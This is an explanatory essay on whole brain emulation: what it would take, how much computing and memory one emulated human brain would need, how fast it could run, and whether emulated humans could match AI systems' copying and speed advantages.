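# Would emulated humans share the copying and speed advantages of digital minds?

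## What is a brain emulation, and why is it offered as an answer to AI's advantages?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain as software. Researchers would record a brain's structure in fine detail, build a computer model from the record, and run the model so that it behaves much as the original brain did. This is informally called "uploading", and an "upload" is an emulation of a particular person. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

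Neuroscientists want such models in order to study memory and decision-making, and clinicians would like to test treatments on them. In debates about AI, people propose emulation as an answer to the advantages AI systems have over humans. An AI system is a program together with a large file of numbers. Its owner can copy the file in minutes, run as many instances as the hardware allows, and move them all to faster chips when those become available. A skilled human takes decades to raise and train, and can't be copied. Drugs, genetic changes or implants might make that person cleverer, but the result would still be one person thinking at about human speed.

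The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, listed four possible outcomes for humans in a world with AI systems more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, living alongside the machines as inferiors, or integration, in which humans become superintelligent too. He preferred integration, and doubted that living as inferiors would be workable, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster. But he wrote that people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match non-biological systems in speed and capacity over the long run.

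Emulation is supposed to let people share AI's advantages and remain themselves. If a human brain can run as a program, the human is software too, and anyone who can copy, back up or speed up software can do the same with the human. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described reading the state out of one uploaded brain and writing it into another, which leaves two identical minds that then diverge as their experiences differ.

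Brain emulation is now offered as an answer to AI's advantages mostly in discussions of AI safety. According to djbinder's LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), the most common proposal is to copy trusted people and run them at digital speed during the critical period around the arrival of very capable AI. djbinder argues against the proposal and wrote the memo with an AI model's help; its appendices are mostly the model's rough estimates. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, describes a larger hope, that an emulated human could modify themselves to become more intelligent and then somehow prevent an AI catastrophe. The essay also opposes the research, arguing that partial progress would speed up AI.

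### What the software would have to contain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neurons pass signals on at synapses, junctions that vary in strength and either excite or quieten the receiving cell. djbinder puts the number of synapses at 170 trillion. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses.

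To turn a map of a brain into a working emulation, a modeller also needs two sets of rules. Firing rules describe how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds, such as how much input sets off a spike or how a synapse weakens briefly after rapid use. Learning rules describe the slower changes in synapses and neurons that lasting memories depend on, which neuroscientists call long-term plasticity. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, and new ones form and old ones disappear over days to weeks.

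djbinder compares the information in a brain scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers that training sets. The comparison is a fair one up to the point where learning comes in. In an artificial network, training and use are separate stages, whereas a brain goes on changing while it works. Leave out the learning rules and the result is a frozen emulation, which can react to what happens but cannot form new lasting memories. djbinder expects plausible behaviour from one for seconds or minutes and no longer. Copies of a colleague who forgets each instruction soon after hearing it would be poor competition for an AI system, so the reply needs the learning rules too.

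The rules are largely the same in everyone, and djbinder thinks most of the differences between individuals lie in the connectome. If that is right, scientists would have to work out the rules more or less once and then scan each new person.

### Measure, model, run

The plan for emulating a brain has changed little since Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set it out in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan as a software model, and simulating the model. Zanichelli and colleagues put more weight on recording living brains, but their plan follows much the same sequence.

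Researchers take measurements from both living and dead brains. In living brains, mostly those of animals, they record activity with electrodes or with microscopes that pick up fluorescent signals from active cells. These recordings show how often and when neurons fire, which a wiring map does not. To map the wiring, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every section at a resolution that shows single synapses. The slicing destroys the brain. Chalmers also discusses non-destructive scanning and gradual replacement, in which tiny devices take over from neurons one at a time, but Sandberg and Bostrom judged both much harder than slicing.

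In the modelling step, software aligns the images, traces each neuron from section to section and identifies the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then choose equations for the cells. The simplest treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. More detailed ones track the separate channels through which charged particles cross the cell's membrane. The modellers adjust the equations until the model's activity matches recordings, if there are any. Otherwise they have to infer the missing values from structure alone, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that this leaves many of those values unconstrained.

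A computer runs the model in small steps of brain time, calculating each neuron's next state from its present state and its inputs. The emulation also needs a robotic or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out its movements. Hanson thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, though very crude fingers, eyes and ears might let one write novels or do mathematics. Researchers can then check the model against recordings they did not use to fit it, and against the original animal's behaviour.

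This plan doesn't require a theory of how brains think. Hanson compared it to "porting" a program, or moving it to a new kind of computer, which a programmer who understands the program's language can do without knowing how the program works. Sandberg and Bostrom made the same point about neuroscience. Suppose that synchronised oscillations bind separate perceptions into one concept, and that these oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their networks. A correct model of those properties will then produce the oscillations, even if the modeller has never heard of them. However, they added that researchers need to understand enough to recognise which data matter. Which data matter is still unsettled. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, signalling peptides and glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) among the things that might prove necessary, and say that only experiments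 can decide.

### Simulation and emulation

The 2008 roadmap and the 2025 survey both define a brain emulation as a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes at a chosen level of detail. They call a model a simulation if it matches what a brain does without reproducing how the brain does it.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation mathematically. Suppose a system has state x and input I, its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its update function is also f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Read strictly, this definition is too demanding for a brain model, because even three neurons can behave chaotically,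 so that tiny initial differences grow until the two systems diverge. But brains think coherently despite being noisy, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. A language model trained on everything one person wrote in a diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if it is asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory from wherever the brain stored it, or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

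Recording more of a person's behaviour would not obviously be enough to recreate them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a record of a person's experiences and actions over a whole lifetime would take less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, so the record would hold at most two bits per synapse, and specifying which neurons each synapse joins would take more. The comparison is crude, since some of the wiring may be predictable from the genome or from other people's brains, but it suggests that behaviour alone is a poor basis for recreating a person. A model that merely talks like someone can already run quickly and in many copies, but the person it imitates does not gain those advantages.

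Zanichelli and colleagues propose that a "minimal brain emulation" must have a complete and verified connectome, diverse cell types, neurons divided into several electrical compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems, and full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections. A frozen emulation would not qualify because it lacks plasticity. They reserve the word "whole" for emulations that include at least 90% of the brain's neurons. Meeting the minimum makes a model a candidate but does not establish how accurate it is.

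### How the idea developed

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea back to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells one by one with synthetic parts. Science fiction writers took it up, and in 1989 Ralph Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first careful technical analysis. He predicted that a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) gave general readers a technical account in which software replaces a conscious brain neuron by neuron.

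In a 1994 article, Hanson turned from the technique to its consequences and argued that copyable workers would transform wages and population. The 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford, lists the proposal's assumptions and estimates the scanning and computing that each level of detail would require, in an attempt to make the proposal testable. In 2010, Chalmers presented uploading to academic philosophers as a way for humans to keep a place among superintelligent machines.

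When Hanson wrote, it was reasonable to think that emulation might arrive before AI. His scenario assumes that AI is hard, so computers match the power of a brain well before anyone can program them to be intelligent. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom still thought emulation had the better-defined goal, because nobody could measure how far AI was from success. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Without Hanson's assumption, emulation has to catch up with AI systems already in use, a harder task than arriving first.

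### What the reply has to establish

For an emulated human to share the advantages of AI, six things have to be true together.

- Emulation is possible: a computer can reproduce what a brain does from causes that scientists are able to measure.
- It is affordable, for one emulation and then for many.
- It is fast, meaning that the emulated person thinks well above human speed.
- It is copyable, and each copy starts work with the original's skills.
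- It comes early enough to affect how things turn out.
- The emulated person is still human in the ways that matter.

These claims depend on one another. Copying looks like the safest of the six, since it seems to follow from being software, but the number of copies depends on cost because each running copy needs its own hardware. Whether emulation arrives "early enough" depends on how quickly AI improves before then. djbinder concedes that emulation may be possible but disputes most of the other claims, arguing that emulations would be expensive, only a few times faster than people, and later than AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans do).

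Whether a brain can be emulated depends first on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. In a computer, the logic operations do not depend on the exact course of the electric currents beneath them, so one machine can emulate another without modelling the currents. A turbulent fluid has no such separation, so predicting its large eddies requires modelling the small ones too. If brains are like computers in this respect, a modeller can ignore detail below some level, but if they are like turbulent fluids, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put that level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. The participants were people interested enough to attend, and nobody has yet tested their answer on a human brain.

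The other assumption is that a brain's function can be computed. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that either brain activity is computable by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, or the parts that are not computable have no effect on behaviour. Chalmers names the main dissenters. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus (1972) and Roger Penrose (1994) held that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that Dreyfus was objecting to machines that follow symbolic rules, and could accept the brain as another sort of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units. This answer also supports emulation, which models neurons. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, but thinks it relies on non-algorithmic quantum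 processes. Chalmers replies that engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same processes. Such a system would not be a program that anyone could copy onto an ordinary computer, so the case for copyable humans depends on Penrose being wrong, although Chalmers's case for AI does not.

The roadmap distinguishes a "species generic" emulation, which would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular, from an "individual" emulation, which would keep most of the memories and skills of one brain. The reply depends on individual emulation, because its appeal is that existing people, whose expertise and judgement others rely on, would gain the powers of software.

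djbinder lists four properties that might set an emulation apart from an AI system built from scratch: it is a specific person, it has human values by construction, its mental abilities are known and bounded, and people may trust it for social or political reasons. djbinder gives little weight to the last two, since engineers could design predictable limits into an AI system more easily than they could inherit them from a brain, and ordinary humans with AI tools are available for positions of trust. What remains is the person and the values, and both depend on the accuracy of the emulation. Drugs and small genetic differences noticeably change how people think and feel, and an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules could drift from its original in a similar way.

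John Searle and Ned Block deny that emulating a brain is enough to produce a mind, while David Chalmers argues that an exact functional duplicate would be conscious. Even if the emulation were conscious, accurate behaviour would not settle whether it was the same person who was scanned or a new person with the same memories.

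## How much computing would one emulated brain need?

One emulated human brain running at human speed would probably need tens of thousands of H100-class AI chips if a moderately detailed model of its cells is good enough, but nobody knows whether it is. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a range for the human brain of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOP/s. The top of that range is a million billion times the bottom, and nearly all of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much biological detail the model must include.

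These figures are for running a finished emulation. Fitting the model to recordings beforehand also takes computing, possibly a lot, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much. Simulating the body and its surroundings would take much less computing than simulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than 0.01% of what the moderately detailed brain model would need.

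### Levels of detail

The range comes from the 2008 roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom sorted possible brain models into eleven levels of detail, from coarsest to finest. For most levels, they multiplied the number of items the model must track by the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. They called the results order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

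| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (petabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 |
| 4 | Single neurons, their spikes and their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 10²² | 10 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| 7 | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
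| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100,000 |
| 9 | Also where those complexes sit inside the cell | 10³⁰ | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹¹ |

The lowest figure, 10¹⁵, is for a model without individual neurons. John Fiala, who proposed the ranking at the 2007 workshop, thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would take at least level 4, which would rule out the lowest figure for uploading a particular person. The level 4 figure of 10¹⁸ looks too low, because Sandberg and Bostrom give 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹.

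The requirement could also exceed 10³⁰, since tracking single molecules would take 10⁴³. Zanichelli and colleagues consider simulation at that level of detail unrealistic even for one neuron. Simulations of individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, while an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. The researchers expect such simulations to help choose settings for simpler models, not to run brains directly.

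The range that most of the workshop's participants favoured, levels 4 to 6, still spans a factor of ten million in the arithmetic required. Between levels 4 and 5 the arithmetic grows ten-thousand-fold while the memory required hardly grows, but from level 6 onwards the memory grows as well.

### The sum for a moderately detailed brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needed for two specific models. The simpler one uses point neurons that gradually leak charge and fire at a threshold. Each incoming spike produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve.

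The more detailed model divides every neuron into five compartments. In each compartment, the computer solves the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how channels in the cell membrane open and close as the voltage changes. Having several compartments lets the branches of a neuron do some processing before the cell body fires. Synapses weaken when used in quick succession and then recover, and this short-term effect is part of the firing rules. On the roadmap's scale, the model is somewhere between levels 4 and 5. It has 430 billion compartments, compared with the 10¹⁵ compartments that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for level 5.

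djbinder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, takes the cost of each neuron and synapse in the detailed case from the *Data Repository* of Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026). The sum is short:

- Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Total: about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, of which 98% is synapses

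Synapses account for most of the computing because there are so many of them. The simulation advances in ticks of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 per second of brain time. At each tick, a synapse needs about 8 operations and a five-compartment neuron about 345. But an average neuron has nearly 2,000 synapses, which together need almost 16,000 operations.

Simplifying the neurons therefore saves very little computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each threshold neuron in their simpler case needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. All the brain's neurons together would then need between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly 90 to 900 times less than the five-compartment neurons. But the simpler case still has 170 trillion synapses, which would add 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even if each needed just one operation per tick. The web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons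 and colleagues, 2025) gives a single round figure of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human-scale model, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.

All of this scales with the synapse count, which is poorly known. The same summary lists the number of human synapses as still to be determined. Sandberg and Bostrom used 10¹⁵, about six times djbinder's figure.

Estimates of how many chips this total requires also differ. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is hardware equal to one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their estimate with xAI's Colossus cluster, whose 100,000 H100s could in theory deliver over 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, emulating the detailed brain would take about 14,000 H100s. djbinder objects that this comparison relies on the chip's tensor cores, circuits that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. Those suit neural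 networks, but a brain's connections are sparse and irregular. The same emulation would take about 209,000 chips using the H100's ordinary circuits, which manage 67 trillion FLOP/s. djbinder's objection seems right, and it raises the number of chips fifteenfold before accounting for memory.

### Moving the data

Before a chip can update a synapse, it has to fetch the synapse's current state from memory. djbinder allows 16 bytes for each synapse, which covers its strength, its short-term state and the address of the neuron it connects to. Reading all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second means moving 27 billion gigabytes every second.

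An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes and can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so reading its whole memory once takes about 27 milliseconds. A tick lasts 0.1 milliseconds, so a chip whose memory is full of synapses is about 270 times too slow to keep an emulation at human speed. Reaching that speed would require leaving most of each chip's memory empty and using about 9 million chips. djbinder supposes that arranging the data better might cut the traffic tenfold, which would still leave around 900,000 chips, over four times as many as the arithmetic needs.

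Hardware trends have made this imbalance worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 had 41 trillion FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory. The American supercomputer El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing speed but only 540 times the memory. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that storing a brain model would be easier than running it fast enough. The 2025 survey names memory capacity and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks.

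Existing simulations support this. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which Cremonesi and colleagues found that reading memory and passing messages between chips were the key limits for every type of neuron model examined, from the simplest to the most detailed. They also describe a human-scale simulation that Lu and colleagues ran on about 14,000 GPUs in 2024. Even with simple one-compartment neurons averaging at most 1,000 input synapses each, it ran far slower than a human brain.

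### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

Most of that traffic is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second on average, so in nearly all of the 10,000 ticks no spike reaches a given synapse, and its state decays along a known curve. An event-driven simulation doesn't update the synapse until a spike arrives, then calculates in one step how far it has decayed and applies the spike.

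The one-step calculation takes more operations than an ordinary update. djbinder counts just under 100: three exponential decays at about 25 operations each, six operations for the effect of the spike, two to deliver the current, and about ten for bookkeeping. But at one spike per second, the computer does this calculation once a second instead of doing 10,000 updates of 8 operations each. This reduces the computing needed for each synapse from 80,000 FLOP/s to about 100, a factor of 800, or 270 if the average rate is three spikes a second.

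The whole simulation gains much less, because the neurons cannot be updated only when events occur, as the synapses can. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that Hodgkin–Huxley equations are hard to convert because they describe voltages that change continuously. At one spike per second, the synapses now need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but the neurons still need 3.0 × 10¹⁷. The total falls about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, nearly all of it for the neurons.

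It is uncertain how much of this saving a real machine would achieve. Spikes would have to travel between thousands of chips, but djbinder notes that published benchmarks of event-driven simulation cover only single chips, and therefore allows for an overall saving of 10 to 50 times. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink in large, densely connected networks with high firing rates, where tracking the events adds significant overhead, and they say that event-driven tools for GPUs are still uncommon. Some specialised chips are already event-driven. Sandia National Laboratories' Hala Point system, built from Intel chips, has capacity for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain would fill 75 such systems by neuron count, but about 1,300 by synapse count.

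Memory traffic falls even more than arithmetic. With about 64 bytes read and written for each event, the total is about 11 million gigabytes a second, roughly 2,500 times less than before. djbinder concludes that traffic no longer limits the machine, but the margin is narrow. Because events arrive at scattered addresses, djbinder expects chips to reach only 10–30% of their rated memory speed. At 10%, the 44,000 chips needed to store the synapses would deliver about 13 million gigabytes a second, barely more than required. At three spikes a second, they would have to reach 25%.

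### Holding 170 trillion synapses

With event-driven updating, the computer reads most synapses only rarely, but it must still store all of them. Once the arithmetic and data traffic have been reduced, storage requirements determine how many chips the emulation needs.

The learning rules also add more to storage than to the other computing requirements. Both models whose requirements Zanichelli and colleagues estimate are frozen emulations. For a synapse to learn, the computer has to store extra information, such as traces of when the cells on each side last fired, the amount of calcium present, and markers for changes that are due to become permanent. djbinder estimates that this doubles the storage per synapse from 16 bytes to 32.

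Engineers could reduce the storage by using half precision, which stores a number in 16 bits instead of 32. The addresses of connections don't shrink, so a frozen synapse goes only from 16 bytes to 10. For a learning synapse, djbinder assumes a saving of about a third. The memo's remaining step is pruning, which deletes the weakest synapses from the model. Dividing the total storage by 80 gigabytes gives the number of chips in each case.

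| What the machine stores | Synapse state | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen, full precision | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| Frozen, half precision | 1.7 petabytes | 21,000 |
| With learning rules, full precision | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |
| With learning rules, half precision | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 |
| The same, with moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 25,000 |
| The same, with aggressive pruning | 1 petabyte | 12,500 |

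djbinder rounds the last three rows down to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, and treats 20,000 as the central estimate. At $2 an hour for each chip, which is the memo's cloud price, the central estimate comes to $40,000 for every hour of running. These are rough estimates, but the arithmetic holds up apart from the generous rounding.

The estimate's weakest assumption is that many synapses can be pruned. Most real synapses are weak and a few are strong, so deleting the weak ones might do little harm, but the memo acknowledges that nobody has validated this in a biologically detailed brain model. Reaching 2 petabytes means discarding over 40% of the synapses, and reaching 1 petabyte means discarding about 70%. Pruning could also limit learning, because experience might later have strengthened some of the weak synapses, and the model can't strengthen a connection it has deleted.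 Without pruning, the estimate is about 44,000.

Even that may be too low, because learning often works through many tiny changes. A half-precision number has only about three significant digits, so adding a tiny change to it may leave it unchanged. If the learning variables have to stay at full precision, each synapse takes 26 bytes, and the machine needs 55,000 H100-equivalents. So even on the memo's own assumptions, the machine could need more than the top of djbinder's range.

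El Capitan, one of the world's leading supercomputers, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, about as much as the largest row in the table. It could just about store one learning human brain at this level of detail, if the necessary data were available. A computer with more memory per processor would need fewer processors, so the H100 count is better read as an indication of scale than as a design.

The learning rules increase storage more than arithmetic. A common model of learning strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Applying that rule only when spikes occur takes around 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Slower processes, such as the growth and loss of synapses, need updating once a second at most. Calcium needs more computation because its level inside each synapse changes continuously, and in some models it drives learning.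 If each update takes about 8 operations, then 100 updates a second across the brain require 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which raises the event-driven total by a little under half. Updating 1,000 times a second, which might be necessary to follow calcium's fast rise, raises the event-driven total about fivefold, to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

djbinder says that storage remains the limit even then. With half precision, an H100's ordinary circuits could manage about 130 trillion FLOP/s, so this heavier load would occupy 13,000 chips working at their full rated speed. Simulations of this kind rarely get near that. At 30% of rated speed the same load would occupy about 44,000 chips, and arithmetic and storage would be equally limiting.

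### Biology that the estimates leave out

More detailed neurons would undo much of the saving. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly realistic model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five. With 500 compartments, the neurons alone would take 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, twice the original total for the whole brain. Event-driven updating would hardly help, because the neurons have to be updated at every tick. At half precision, the arithmetic would need about 230,000 H100s, and memory would no longer determine the machine's size.

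Neither of the 2025 models includes glia or neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. According to a reply posted under an Asimov Press article, basically no computational brain models simulate glia, and there is even less data on glia than on neurons.

Many of these processes are slow, so simulating them takes little arithmetic. Signalling peptides, for instance, linger because the brain has no specific mechanism for clearing them away. Suppose a model adds one slowly changing chemical level at every synapse and updates it once a second with 8 operations. The updates take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a tiny addition. But storing one extra four-byte number for each of 170 trillion synapses takes 0.7 petabytes, which would require 8,500 more H100s. Storing a hundred such numbers per synapse would require 850,000.

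How much computing the missing biology adds depends on how finely a model has to represent it. If a neuromodulator has roughly the same effect throughout a region of the brain, the model needs only one extra number for that region, which adds a negligible amount. If the chemistry at each synapse or inside each compartment matters, the estimate rises towards the roadmap's level 6, with 10²⁵ FLOP/s and a thousand petabytes, and no existing machine could run the emulation at human speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, argued that signalling outside the main neuron-to-neuron channel would add little to the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks. That is some reason for optimism, but a model that performs those tasks well could still get a person's moods or memories wrong.

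### Doing the same work by any method

Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough, given the right software, to perform tasks as well as a human brain does by any method. Emulation is one such method, and it probably uses more computing than necessary.

He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four kinds of evidence. The first, which he trusted most, was the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance at tasks. The second scaled up from artificial systems that already do the work of a small part of the brain, such as the retina. The third was an upper limit based on the brain's energy use and the physics of computation. The fourth, which he considered more briefly, was how much information the brain's parts can send one another. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, that estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷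 are plausible, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He stressed that the science is unsettled and acknowledged that the experts he reached may have leaned towards low numbers.

Dividing the computing the emulation needs by Carlsmith's estimate gives the fidelity overhead, the extra computing needed to reproduce a brain's biology instead of just doing its work. Without software optimizations, the overhead is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹⁵, or about 14,000. Event-driven updating and half precision reduce djbinder's estimate for the emulation, including learning rules, to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which lowers the overhead to between 300 and 1,000. djbinder counts each half-precision operation as half an operation because a chip can do two in the time of one ordinary operation. Counting every operation in full gives an overhead of about 600 to 3,000.

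Most of the remaining overhead comes from the neurons. If simple threshold neurons replace the five-compartment cells, the synapses stay event-driven, and learning is left out, the total drops to about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, only 20 times Carlsmith's figure. So the overhead could be a factor of 20 or 14,000, depending on which model turns out to be adequate and how well people write the software. Both figures are estimates of the computing that a chosen level of detail requires, not properties of brains.

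Carlsmith's range makes the overhead even less certain. Before savings, the overhead is a factor of over a million if 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's work, and 140 if it takes 10¹⁷. If it takes 10²¹, the ratio falls below one, and the five-compartment model would probably be too simple to think like a person. Carlsmith also estimated a sufficient amount of computing rather than the minimum, so more efficient methods may exist. He did not claim that anyone knows how to write the software, which he said might be very hard to create.

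The ratio suggests that most of an emulation's computing goes into reproducing how a particular brain works, and that a system built only to do the same tasks could skip much of it. That extra computing may be exactly what someone needs to survive as an upload, but it is mostly wasted if the goal is only to get the work done, unless a smaller model trained to imitate the emulation could do without it.

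The hardware gap is probably wider than the factor of 300 to 1,000 suggests, because storage, not arithmetic, determines how many chips the emulation needs. A system running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 15 H100s using their ordinary circuits, or about one if its computations suit the tensor cores, as those of neural networks do. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out memory, and a real system might need several times as many chips to hold its data. The central estimate for one emulated person is 20,000 H100s.

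## How fast could an emulated brain run?

A machine with 20,000 H100s would probably run an emulated person at between one and three times human speed. djbinder's memo gives a more optimistic estimate of about five times. The fastest reported simulation of a network with as many neurons as a human brain ran at about a sixty-fifth of human speed, and its neurons were very simple. Some simulations run about 20 times faster than biology, but their networks are about a millionth the size of a human brain.

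A speed multiple is the number of seconds of brain time a machine simulates per second of clock time. Many papers report the inverse, so a reported figure of 100 seconds of clock time per second of brain time is a speed multiple of 0.01.

### Speeds measured so far

The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes a model of it with 68 billion spiking neurons, tested on a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. The model's activity resembled what experimenters see in animals. A survey of large simulations in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives its speed as 416 seconds of computing for each second of brain time. The cerebellum is easier to simulate than its number of neurons suggests, because they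 average only about 85 synapses each, compared with nearly 2,000 for the brain as a whole.

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) went on to simulate the whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 GPUs. This "Digital Brain" ran more slowly when its neurons fired more often. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons averaged 7 spikes per second, 79 seconds at 15 spikes, and 119 seconds at 30. djbinder's figure of 1/120 of human speed is the slowest of these. Cortical neurons usually fire fewer than 7 times a second, so 1/65 is the fairer figure for ordinary activity. However, the model uses simple threshold neurons, has no learning rules and leaves out the delays before spikes arrive.

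The most detailed of the recent large simulations is of a mouse's cortex. Researchers at the University of Electro-Communications ran it with the Allen Institute on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. It has almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025), and it models each neuron as a tree of compartments. Simulating one second of brain time took about 32 seconds, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works*, a short blog post (Liarokapis, 2025). The simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, with about 70 neurons on each.

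Researchers at Jülich in Germany are preparing a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, for the JUPITER supercomputer. Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had already demonstrated that such a network could run there. But *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, by Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), presents that size as a projection. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. To judge whether larger networks would fit, they had a few GPUs build their shares of the network without simulating any activity, so this test did not measure speed. Their smaller model of the macaque monkey's visual cortex ran at about one fifteenth of real time.

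The newest human-scale simulation is CerebroSim, which runs on China's LineShine supercomputer. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that it simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes. They state that the main part of a run took about 2,900 seconds of computing, but not how much brain time it covered, so readers can't calculate how fast it ran compared with a biological brain.

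| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Type of neuron | Speed multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | About 6 trillion (estimated from 85 per neuron) | K computer | Simple spiking | 0.0024 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Simple threshold | 0.008 to 0.015 |
| Mouse cortex | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | Many compartments | 0.03 |
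| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | Single point | 0.07 |
| Jülich cortex-scale network | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER | Single point | None (projection) |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine | Simple threshold | Not reported |

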